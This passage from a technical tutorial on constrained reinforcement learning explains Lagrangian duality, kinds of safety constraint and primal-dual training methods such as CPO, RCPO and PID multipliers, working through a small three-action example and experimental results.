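$$L(\pi,\boldsymbol\lambda) = V_1^{\pi} + \sum_{i=2}^{d}\lambda_i\,\big(V_i^{\pi} - c_i\big).$$

For fixed prices, the thresholds only subtract a constant. Maximising the Lagrangian is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r_1 + \lambda_2 r_2 + \dots + \lambda_d r_d$, which is a weighted sum. Its highest value is the dual function,

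$$D(\boldsymbol\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi,\boldsymbol\lambda).$$

$D(\boldsymbol\lambda)$ is at least as large as the best reward available under the constraints. A feasible policy has $V_i^{\pi} \geq c_i$, so the terms added to its reward are zero or positive, and its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. Each set of multipliers $\boldsymbol\lambda$ therefore gives an upper bound, and the dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the lowest bound. This search has one unknown per constraint, however large the model is, and $D$ is convex. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible reward.

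In the small example,

$$D(\lambda) = \max\big(10 - 4\lambda,\ \ 6\lambda,\ \ 4\big),$$

where the terms belong to A, B and C in that order. At prices below 1 the agent prefers A and violates the constraint. At prices above 1 it prefers B and is safer than it needs to be. The lowest point is at $\lambda = 1$, where $D$ is 6. This equals the answer from the linear programme, so the gap is zero.

### Why the gap is zero

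Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero whenever the rewards are bounded and a strictly feasible policy exists, meaning one that meets every constraint with some margin. The result also holds for continuous states and actions. They prove it by studying how $V^*(\mathbf{c})$, the highest value of objective 1 under thresholds $\mathbf{c}$, changes with $\mathbf{c}$.

They begin by showing that $V^*$ is concave. Take two lists of thresholds, $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{c}'$, with best policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and occupancy measures $\rho$ and $\rho'$. For any $m$ between 0 and 1, the mixture $m\rho + (1-m)\rho'$ is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. Values are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy meets the thresholds $m\mathbf{c} + (1-m)\mathbf{c}'$ and earns $mV^*(\mathbf{c}) + (1-m)V^*(\mathbf{c}')$. The best policy for the mixed thresholds must do at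 least as well:

$$V^*\big(m\mathbf{c} + (1-m)\mathbf{c}'\big) \geq m\,V^*(\mathbf{c}) + (1-m)\,V^*(\mathbf{c}').$$

A standard theorem of convex analysis does the rest. With one constraint, its argument is easy to picture. Plot $V^*$ against the threshold. Because the curve is concave, a straight line can touch it at the chosen threshold $c$ and lie on or above it everywhere else. If the slope of this line is $-\lambda^*$, then for every other threshold $c'$,

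$$V^*(c') \leq V^*(c) - \lambda^*(c' - c).$$

Now take any policy $\pi$ and set $c' = V_2^{\pi}$. The policy meets this threshold exactly, so $V_1^{\pi}$ is at most $V^*(c')$, and the inequality becomes

$$V_1^{\pi} + \lambda^*\big(V_2^{\pi} - c\big) \leq V^*(c).$$

The left side is the Lagrangian of $\pi$ at multiplier $\lambda^*$. Since no policy has a Lagrangian above $V^*(c)$, $D(\lambda^*)$ is at most $V^*(c)$. It also can't be lower, so the two are equal.

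Because a strictly feasible policy exists, $c$ is not at the limit of what is attainable. At that limit, the only line touching the curve may be vertical, and then no finite Lagrange multiplier works.

### What the multiplier measures

The multiplier is the amount of reward lost per unit of tightening, which is the steepness of the line. In the small example, $V^*(c) = 10 - c$ for thresholds between 0 and 10, so raising the safety threshold from 4 to 5 lowers the best task score from 6 to 5. A threshold that the agent would exceed anyway has a multiplier of zero.

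This is useful to people who can set a safety standard but can't say how much task performance a point of safety is worth. The multiplier is the exchange rate that their standard implies. However, the rate may hold only near the current threshold. If C gave (7, 7), each additional point of safety would reduce task performance by 0.43 points up to a threshold of 7 and by 2.33 points beyond it. Because $V^*$ is concave, extrapolating from the current multiplier to a much stricter standard can underestimate the loss in task performance but never overestimate it.

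### The same front, but not always the same policy

A multiplier of $\lambda$ corresponds to a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ on objective 1 and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on objective 2. As the threshold rises, the multiplier rises too, and the solution moves along the front as it does when a designer shifts weight to objective 2. Paternain and colleagues conclude that thresholds and weights trace the same Pareto front.

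Thresholds and weights do not correspond one to one. In the original example, every threshold between 0 and 10 has a multiplier of 1, which means equal weights. If C gives (7, 7), however, every task weight from 0.3 to 0.7 corresponds to the single threshold of 7.

Finding the right multiplier may therefore not identify the right policy. At $\lambda = 1$ in the original example, A, B and all their mixtures tie with a Lagrangian of 6, and only the constraint determines that the agent should choose A with probability 0.6. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a base between them. It can stay in a region but not in the base. The optimal policy is to choose between the two available moves with equal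 probability, which splits the agent's time equally among the three places. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If one multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in that multiplier's region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy ties.

Such ties are common because they arise whenever all the optimal policies of a constrained problem are stochastic. Training may then return the wrong policy even with the right multiplier.

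### On average, in every run or at every step

These constraints limit averages, so they permit rare but severe violations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) calls such constraints "soft" because the agent may take extremely costly actions as long as it rarely has the opportunity. For example, an average limit of 1 unit of damage per run allows one run in 1,000 to cause 1,000 units if the others cause none.

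*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of how widely outcomes can vary under a limit on average damage. An agent can go left any number of times before going right, which ends the episode. Each move left earns a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of damage. If average damage may not exceed 5, one optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. It causes no damage in 17% of episodes, more than 10 units in 13%, and more than 20 in 2%. If damage may never exceed 5, the optimal policy goes left exactly five times. Both policies earn 5 on average, so the stricter limit does not reduce average reward here, although the agent has to count its moves.

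*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint. The table shows the main ones, together with the "anytime" constraint from a similar list in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024).

| Constraint | Requirement | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average | expected total cost is at most $\kappa$ | a few runs have an extremely high cost |
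| Chance | a run enters an unsafe state with probability at most $\delta$ | up to a share $\delta$ of runs fail, however badly |
| Every run | total cost is at most $\kappa$ with probability 1 | the cost exceeds $\kappa$ partway through, if later steps can reduce it |
| Anytime | the running total never exceeds $\kappa$ | one step uses up the whole budget |
| Every step | the cost of each step is at most $\kappa$ with probability 1 | many small costs add up |

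The "every run" and "anytime" constraints differ only when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels. The car may finish its trip within its fuel budget, but the "anytime" constraint also requires that it never run out of fuel on the way.

In the small example, the choice between these constraints changes the best policy:

| Requirement | Best policy | Average task score | Average safety score | Runs with safety below 4 |
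|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety at least 4 | A 60%, B 40% | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Safety at least 4 in 90% of runs | A 10%, C 90% | 4.6 | 3.6 | 10% |
| Safety at least 4 in every run | C | 4 | 4 | 0% |

A policy can meet either of the first two requirements without meeting the other. The policy with the best average fails in most runs, and the one that succeeds in 90% of runs averages below 4.

A strict enough limit on an average can still guarantee something about whole runs. The probability that a run contains any unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps per run, so limiting that average to 0.05 keeps at least 95% of runs entirely safe. Mestres and colleagues trained their robots with an average constraint of this type because constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning. However, the average constraint can be stricter than the 95% guarantee requires.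 If a robot that falls stays in an unsafe state for 100 steps, the limit allows a fall in only 0.05% of runs, rather than 5%.

Discounting weakens this guarantee. Mestres and colleagues derive a formula by which the 5% bound for a 500-step run rises to about 6.5% with $\gamma = 0.999$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it exceeds 100%, so the constraint guarantees nothing about whole runs.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) offers a compromise between averages and worst cases. It replaces each reward $r$ with

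$$t - \frac{1}{\beta}\max(t - r,\ 0).$$

With the best $t$, the average of this quantity equals the average of the worst fraction $\beta$ of rewards. For a fixed $t$, the quantity is an ordinary reward, so the zero-gap theorem applies as long as a strictly feasible policy exists. The designer still has to search for the best $t$.

Average constraints also let an agent behave recklessly in states it rarely reaches, because these hardly affect the average. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the probability of eventual failure from every state, and require a deterministic policy so that people can explain its choices. They found that simple learning methods may then never settle on a policy. In their example, an agent's objective is to finish quickly, and the quickest route is left, towards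 a trap. The permitted probability of failure is 0.85. Always going left fails with probability 0.89, so the learner switches to going right. But going left once and right from then on fails with probability 0.82, which is within the limit, so the learner switches back to left and the cycle repeats forever.

### Where the theory stops

*No strictly feasible policy.* Suppose an agent can choose any point on a quarter circle from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so that the best task score is $\sqrt{100 - c^2}$. The multiplier is 2.1 at a safety threshold of 9, 7.0 at 9.9 and 22.3 at 9.99. At 10, the highest attainable threshold, no finite multiplier is large enough. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, bound the multiplier for a single constraint. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some policy beats the threshold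 by $\xi$, then

$$\lambda^* \leq \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\xi}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 1,000 for a margin of 0.1 and 100,000 for a margin of 0.001. Finite models don't need a margin to have a zero duality gap, because they can be written as linear programmes, which have no gap whenever they have an optimal solution. In the small example with a threshold of 10, only B is feasible and the gap is still zero, but every multiplier of 1 or more is optimal.

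*Deterministic policies.* If the agent in the small example must choose a single action, the best feasible choice with safety at least 4 is C, which scores 4. The dual function doesn't change, because its maximum always belongs to a single action anyway. Its lowest value is still 6, so a gap of 2 opens. The gap depends on the threshold:

| Safety threshold | Lowest dual value | Best single action | Gap |
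|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 (A) | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 (C) | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 (C) | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 (B) | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 (B) | 0 |

The proof fails because the best score now falls in steps as the threshold rises, so it isn't a concave function of the threshold. No value of the Lagrange multiplier leads to C, and no choice of weights does either.

McMahan notes that finding the best deterministic policy is also NP-hard for average, chance, every-run and anytime constraints. For an average constraint, however, the linear programme finds the best randomised policy efficiently. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the anytime case is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. If the agent can take or leave an item at each time step, and each item has a reward and a cost, then choosing the best items within the budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. With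 two or more anytime constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. For a single average, every-run or anytime constraint, McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as the designer wants. No such algorithm is possible for chance constraints unless P equals NP.

In many continuous problems, deterministic policies are enough. Rozada and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if the probability of starting in or moving to any particular state is zero. The agent can then use irrelevant details of the state as a source of randomness. For example, if each episode in the small example began with a random number between 0 and 1, the agent could choose A when the number is below 0.6 and B otherwise. This policy is deterministic and scores (6, 4), but the people affected could predict its choices no better than a coin toss.

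*Limited policy classes.* A neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues assume that it can match the action probabilities of any policy to within a total difference of $\varepsilon$ in every state. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the lowest dual value then differs from the true optimum by at most

$$\big(1 + \textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

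where the multipliers are those for slightly tighter thresholds. With one multiplier of 1, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is at most 2, on a scale where total reward can reach 100. But Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that common networks don't satisfy the assumption, because they output only the mean and perhaps the spread of a distribution. Such a network can't represent a policy that steers left around an obstacle in 60% of cases and right in the rest. Its most likely action might be to drive straight into the obstacle.

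In a robust problem, the designer is unsure of the transition probabilities and wants the constraints to hold, and the reward to be high, under the worst plausible ones. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a non-zero duality gap. The agent earns the main reward in one state and the constraint reward in another. It can try to move from the first to the second, but the attempt fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for the main reward is that attempts usually succeed, and the worst case for the constraint is that they usually fail. Each policy therefore has a different occupancy measure in each case, so the mixing step in the proof of strong duality no longer works.

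Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a threshold of 1, which no policy can meet because the highest attainable value is 2/9. Their formulas also give a small gap at an attainable threshold of 0.1 with $\gamma = 0.5$, where the best policy earns 1.727 and the lowest dual value is 1.755.

This gap, too, depends on which policies the designer permits. Ma and colleagues consider policies that choose actions at random at each step. Miryoosefi and colleagues let the agent draw one policy before each run and follow it throughout, so the policies' value vectors mix linearly. If in 45% of runs the agent always tries to move, and in the rest it never tries, it meets the threshold of 0.1 and earns 1.755, which closes the gap.

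## Training a policy under constraints

When the linear programme can't be used, the agent must learn a policy by trial and error while the training algorithm searches for the right Lagrange multipliers. This search is worthwhile because the duality gap is zero, meaning that the dual problem has the same optimal value as the original constrained problem.

### The primal-dual loop

Most methods alternate between improving the policy (the "primal" variable) and adjusting the multipliers (the "dual" variables):

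1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ for a batch of episodes and estimate its value on each objective.
2. Improve the policy on the priced reward $r_1 + \lambda_2 r_2 + \dots + \lambda_d r_d$ with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Raise the multiplier of each objective that fell short of its threshold, and lower the multiplier of each objective that exceeded it.
4. Repeat with the new policy and multipliers.

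The update in step 3 is

$$\lambda_{i,k+1} = \big[\lambda_{i,k} + \eta\,(c_i - V_i^{\pi_k})\big]_+ ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $[x]_+$ means $x$ or zero, whichever is larger. If $\pi_k$ maximises the Lagrangian, then $V_i^{\pi_k} - c_i$ is the slope of the dual function $D$ in the direction of $\lambda_i$. The update therefore moves downhill on $D$, towards its lowest value.

A large multiplier makes the policy update large, which can destabilise training. To prevent this, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, divide the penalised reward by $1+\lambda$. Changing the scale of the reward can also cause problems. If the designer multiplies the task reward by ten, the right multiplier grows tenfold, and the old step size for updating it is now too small. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient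 to the same length as the reward gradient. In a simulated navigation task, training then ran almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

### Why the small example never settles

In the small example, A gives task and safety scores of (10, 0), B gives (0, 10) and C gives (4, 4). With a safety threshold of 4, the best policy picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Suppose the agent fully optimises its policy in every round. Below a multiplier of 1 its best response is always A, which falls 4 short on safety. Above 1 it is always B, which exceeds the threshold by 6. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting multiplier of 0.5, training goes as follows:

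| Round | Multiplier | Policy | Safety score | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A | 0 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | A | 0 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 | B | 10 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | A | 0 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | B | 10 | −0.6 |

The multiplier is now back at 0.5 and the cycle repeats forever. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1, but the policy still jumps between A and B. Fixing the multiplier at exactly 1 doesn't help either, because A, B and all their mixtures then tie. Over each cycle, the agent picks A in three rounds out of five, so its average is (6, 4), which is the optimum, but no single policy produced during training plays that mixture.

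Deep reinforcement learning usually changes the policy gradually. Let $p$ be the probability of A, with B chosen otherwise. Small gradient steps then give

$$p \leftarrow p + 10\,\eta_p\,(1-\lambda), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 10\,\eta\,(p - 0.6).$$

The right answer, $p = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 1$, is a fixed point of these updates, but training doesn't approach it. The multiplier rises while $p$ is above 0.6, but $p$ starts to fall only after the multiplier has passed 1. When $p$ returns to 0.6, the multiplier is at its peak, so $p$ keeps falling. With very small steps, $p$ and $\lambda$ circle the answer at a constant distance, and with larger steps the circle can widen. If both step sizes are 0.01, one cycle takes about 63 rounds.

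### Early remedies

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to be nearly feasible. Their example is a factory robot arm that could hurt people nearby while it learns to assemble a product. At each update, their method, CPO, estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then finds the change that raises reward most while keeping the estimated cost within its limit $d$ and the policy inside a "trust region", a limit $\delta$ on how far the action probabilities may move on average. This calculation also produces the multiplier, so CPO doesn't carry one over from the previous update. If no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost.

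In the small example, CPO would raise $p$ to 0.6, where the safety score falls to 4, and stop there. It doesn't oscillate, because the constraint limits each step directly.

Achiam and colleagues prove that if CPO solves each update exactly, the expected cost $J_C$ of the next policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \leq d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking one action with the new policy instead of the old one. Suppose $\delta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon_C = 0.1$, and each step costs between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new policy can exceed the limit by at most 1.27, and the total discounted cost can't exceed 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound allows an excess of 140, although the total can't exceed 100. The bound may therefore not restrict cost at all at the discount factors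 most people use.

CPO did better in experiments than its bound suggests. Simulated robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. CPO kept the cost close to its limit for most of training, whereas an ordinary primal-dual method often overshot or overcorrected. With a four-legged robot, the primal-dual method roughly met the constraint until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks but reduced the reward substantially. Fixed penalties did no better on the four-legged robot. A penalty of 1 led to huge costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never earned any reward.

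CPO is more complicated to run than a multiplier update, and Stooke and colleagues note that simple multiplier methods matched or beat it in a 2019 comparison. Researchers are still developing the approach, for example in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) keep the multiplier in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO). Their method multiplies the cost by it and subtracts the result from the reward at every step. The critic's estimates of future rewards change fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so the policy has time to adapt to each value of the multiplier. They prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy with probability one, under standard conditions on step sizes and stability and a stronger assumption that an agent that only tries to reduce its discounted cost can't get stuck at a policy that violates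 the constraint. The theorem doesn't establish that the policy is optimal, although Stooke and colleagues cite it as doing so.

The experiments compared fixed penalties with RCPO on six simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque below 25%. For a two-legged running robot, a fixed penalty of 0.00001 gave a reward of 2,462 at 41% torque, and a penalty of 0.1 gave a reward of about zero at 14%. RCPO found a useful compromise, earning 1,547 at 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit. For a two-legged walker, however, training without a penalty earned 3,364 at 24.6% torque. RCPO earned 592 at 25.2%, so it missed a far better policy that met the constraint.

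Stooke and colleagues treated the swings as a problem in control engineering. The ordinary update sets the multiplier according to the running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. A controller of this kind responds late and tends to overshoot. They added two terms:

$$\lambda_k = \big[K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big]_+ .$$

$\Delta_k$ is the current cost minus its limit, $I_k$ is the running total of these differences (never below zero), and $\partial_k$ is the increase in cost since the previous round, if any. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. The $K_P$ term responds immediately to a violation, and the $K_D$ term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

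Adding only the proportional term damps the swings in the gradual version of the small example. With $K_P = 0.1$, they shrink by about 95% over 63 rounds, the length of one cycle without the term, and the policy settles at $p = 0.6$. This works because the policy changes gradually and can represent the mixture. An agent that fully optimised its policy after every change in the multiplier would still jump between A and B.

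On simulated robots, the first term removed most of the swings and gave higher rewards for the same total violation. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and rewards fell.

### Recent methods

Two papers from 2026 show where the field has gone since. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a temporary surcharge to the multiplier whenever the policy violates the constraint. If $g$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit and $\nabla g$ is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, the price becomes

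$$\lambda + \alpha\,\frac{[g]_+}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula comes from asking for the smallest change in the parameters that would remove a fraction $\alpha$ of the violation. Where the cost changes steeply, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. Where it is nearly flat, the policy needs a bigger push. The surcharge vanishes once the policy is feasible, so it doesn't alter which policies solve the original problem.

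Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety problems, with the average cost per episode limited to 25. The table gives the return on five of the tasks, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | CSPO | Ordinary multiplier | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) |
| Running robot | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |
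| Hopping robot | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| Pressing buttons | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) |
| Reaching goals | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |

CSPO had the highest return of the methods that met the limit on all four navigation tasks, two of which are in the table. Its lead over the ordinary multiplier is modest, and the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap on all of the five tasks in the table except the hopping robot. Several older methods did better than CSPO on the running robot. PID control did well with the walking and running robots but very badly at navigation, perhaps because its constants suited only some of the tasks. CSPO also has a constant to choose, $\alpha$, which Belouadah and colleagues set to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation.

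*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) applies the multiplier only to cost above the budget in each episode, so a low-cost episode can't make up for a high-cost one. The policy receives the remaining budget as an input and can become more careful as the budget runs out. During training, the program draws the starting budget at random between 0 and 30 and learns a multiplier for each value, so the user can choose a budget after training.

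They tested each change separately on a task in which a simulated car drives to goals past hazards, with a budget of 25:

| Constraint | Budget chosen | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | before training | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% | 54 |
| Average cost | after training | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% | 46 |
| Average excess | before training | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33 |
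| Average excess | after training | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31 |

A policy can thus meet the average limit and still exceed the budget in more than a third of episodes. With the budget chosen after training, penalizing the excess cut this share from 36% to 9% and lowered the return by only 2%. However, an excess can't be negative, so no policy can keep its average excess strictly below zero, and the ordinary update could raise the multiplier but never lower it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires solve this by allowing a small excess. On all sixteen navigation tasks, their full method had a higher return than every earlier method they tested. They acknowledge that part of the advantage comes from other design choices, such as a critic that learns the whole distribution of returns, and they offer no theoretical guarantee for the full method.

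Multipliers are only one way to look for a suitable trade-off. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) treats the reward and the costs as separate objectives, as Pareto-front methods do. Its framework, Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3), trains a policy for the current preference among the objectives while learning which preference produces a policy that meets the constraints. The designer chooses a method for each part. One combination reproduces the ordinary multiplier method, and Huang and colleagues report that new combinations perform better. One of these learns a set of feasible policies, for designers who don't yet know the exact constraint threshold.

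Separating the two parts is useful because the policy does not have to maximise a weighted sum. In the small example, learning the weights of a weighted sum still produces the jump between A and B. The Chebyshev rule avoids this because the safety score changes smoothly with the weight, so a program can settle at 0.6 by lowering the weight on task after each safety shortfall and raising it after each surplus.

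### The monitoring problem

In the monitoring problem, the three-state example from the previous section, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues require an agent to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the base between them. The optimal policy moves at random and splits its time equally among the three states.

The agent earns 1 for each step in the base and $\lambda_i$ for each step in region $i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the multiplier for that region and $i$ is 1 or 2. Since the agent can't stay in the base, the most it can earn by using the base is $(1+\lambda_i)/2$ per step, by alternating between the base and region $i$. Staying in region $i$ earns $\lambda_i$ per step, which is more when $\lambda_i > 1$.

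| Multipliers | Best behaviour | Time in base | Time in region 1 | Time in region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_2 < \lambda_1 < 1$ | alternate between base and region 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 < 1$ | alternate between base and either region | 1/2 | 1/2 in total | (shared with region 1) |
| $\lambda_1 > 1$ and $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$ | stay in region 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ | anything | any | any | any |

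The first three rows all violate a constraint. In the second, even an equal split leaves each region with only a quarter of the time. In the last row, every step earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the right policy to any other. So no weighted combination of these rewards will teach the agent the policy its designer wants.

An agent with a memory could meet the requirements without any random choice. It could repeat a six-step tour: base, region 1, region 1, base, region 2, region 2. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the multipliers to supply such a memory, by making them part of the state that the policy observes. Their method has two phases:

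1. *Training.* Draw multipliers at random and train a single policy to maximise the priced reward for whatever multipliers it receives. The multipliers don't follow the usual update in this phase.
2. *Execution.* Start with all multipliers at zero. Run the policy for a fixed number of steps, update each multiplier according to the shortfall or surplus in those steps, give the new values to the policy and continue for as long as the agent operates.

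A multiplier tracks how far the agent's time in a region falls short of the requirement. When the shortfall grows large enough, the policy sends the agent to that region and keeps it there until the shortfall is made up. In a test on the three-state problem, the policy kept switching between always leaving region 1 and always staying there. Neither behaviour meets the requirements on its own, but with the switching, the agent spent an average of exactly one third of its time in region 1.

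Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove two results about this procedure. With probability one, the long-run average of every constrained reward meets its threshold. The expected long-run average of the main reward is at least

$$P^* - \frac{\eta B^2}{2},$$

where $P^*$ is the best feasible value and $B$ bounds how far a single reward can lie from its threshold. The proof assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, that the policy is optimal for every set of multipliers, and that the rewards collected between updates are an unbiased estimate of the policy's value. In the small example $B$ is 6, so a step size of 0.01 keeps the average task score within 0.18 of the optimum. The price of a small step is a slow response. Starting from zero, the agent would choose A about 25 times before it first chose B, compared with three times for a step size of 0.1.

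The theorem doesn't provide a final optimal policy. If someone stops updating the multipliers and keeps the current policy, the agent may stay in one region forever. The method therefore suits a patrol robot that runs continuously and can visit neglected regions later, but not a task the agent performs only once.

They also tested it with a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements. Continuing ordinary primal-dual training while the agent works would also meet the requirements on long-run average, but the policy would have to relearn its behaviour after each switch. On the three-state problem, it took about 8,000 rounds to respond after a multiplier passed 1, and the violations in the meantime were larger.

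### The average policy and the last one

Many guarantees for primal-dual training concern the average of all the policies produced along the way. The argument is short. The multiplier rises by at least $\eta$ times each shortfall, or falls by at most $\eta$ times each surplus. Adding up $K$ rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(c_i - V_i^{\pi_k}\big) \leq \frac{\lambda_{i,K+1} - \lambda_{i,1}}{\eta K}.$$

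If the multiplier stays bounded, the right side shrinks to zero, and so does any average shortfall. The multiplier stays bounded if some policy satisfies the constraints with slack, but it can grow without limit if no policy can meet the thresholds.

Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, prove a bound of this kind for mobile networks in which base stations have energy budgets and users have limits on how often they switch stations. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, the average violation over $K$ training episodes is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{K}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many episodes. The proof assumes that each policy is within a fixed distance of the best response to the current prices, but not that the policies converge. It also uses expected violations, while the algorithm uses only noisy samples.

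In the cycle from the small example, the average shortfall over five rounds is zero, but a designer who stops at a random round has a 60% chance of ending up with A, which scores zero on safety. To benefit from the guarantee, the designer must save the policies and draw one at random before each episode. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that storing every version of a large network is impractical. Averaging the networks' parameters is no substitute, because a network halfway between one that picks A and one that picks B might pick C.

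The last policy is reliable when only one policy maximises the Lagrangian at the right multipliers, because the policies then approach the optimum as the multipliers converge. This condition fails whenever all the optimal policies are random, as in the small example. Researchers have proved that the last policy converges for some modified methods, including ones for language models.

A limit on the average over episodes also doesn't restrict what happens within a single episode. Jeong and colleagues note that a penalty that stays fixed during an episode discourages energy use equally at every time step, so a base station may use up its energy budget early. They compared this with a penalty that rises at every time step in which use exceeds the allowance. The second method nearly reached its final performance after one training episode. But its penalty starts each episode at zero, and under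 a tight budget it could rise too slowly to prevent early overuse. Neither penalty guarantees that a particular run stays within budget, so Jeong and colleagues also restrict actions directly by forcing a base station to switch off when it lacks enough energy for another time step.

### Signs of trouble in training curves

The clearest warning is when the cost and the multiplier oscillate, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. Stooke and colleagues identify this pattern as typical of a badly tuned integral controller. If the multiplier jumps between very low and very high values, the step size is probably too large, even if the cost looks steady, and the reward usually suffers. A sudden rise in cost late in training may mean the agent has learned a new skill, as with the robot that learned to run.

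Averaging can hide both oscillation and constraint violations. If several training runs oscillate out of step, their mean may look flat and feasible although no single run has settled. Surpluses can also cancel shortfalls within a run, so Stooke and colleagues add up only the violations. In the small example, this total grows by 12 in every five-round cycle, while the net shortfall stays at zero. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) also adds up violations over the whole of training and calls the total "cost regret".

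Belouadah and colleagues suggest measuring how often the policy violates the constraint after the first 30% of training, how many rounds it takes to recover, and how much reward it keeps while recovering. Recovery time alone isn't enough. In the small example, training returns to a feasible policy after only 1.5 rounds on average, but it violates the constraint in 60% of rounds, and the violations never stop.

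These measures describe training, so the designer should also freeze the final policy and test it over many new episodes, recording both the average cost and how often individual episodes exceed the limit. If the multiplier keeps rising while the violation stays the same, the thresholds may be infeasible, so better tuning may not help.

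## What to do when no policy meets all the constraints

In the small example, action A gives task and safety scores of (10, 0), B gives (0, 10) and C gives (4, 4), and the agent may choose among them at random. No policy can average at least 6 on both scores, because with a weight of one half on each, its weighted sum would have to be at least 6, and the highest any policy can reach is 5.

The same argument works for any infeasible thresholds in a finite problem where the agent may randomise, because there are always non-negative weights for which the best attainable weighted sum is lower than the weighted sum of the thresholds. The hard part is finding those weights and being sure that no policy has a higher weighted sum than the best one found.

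### Multipliers that never stop growing

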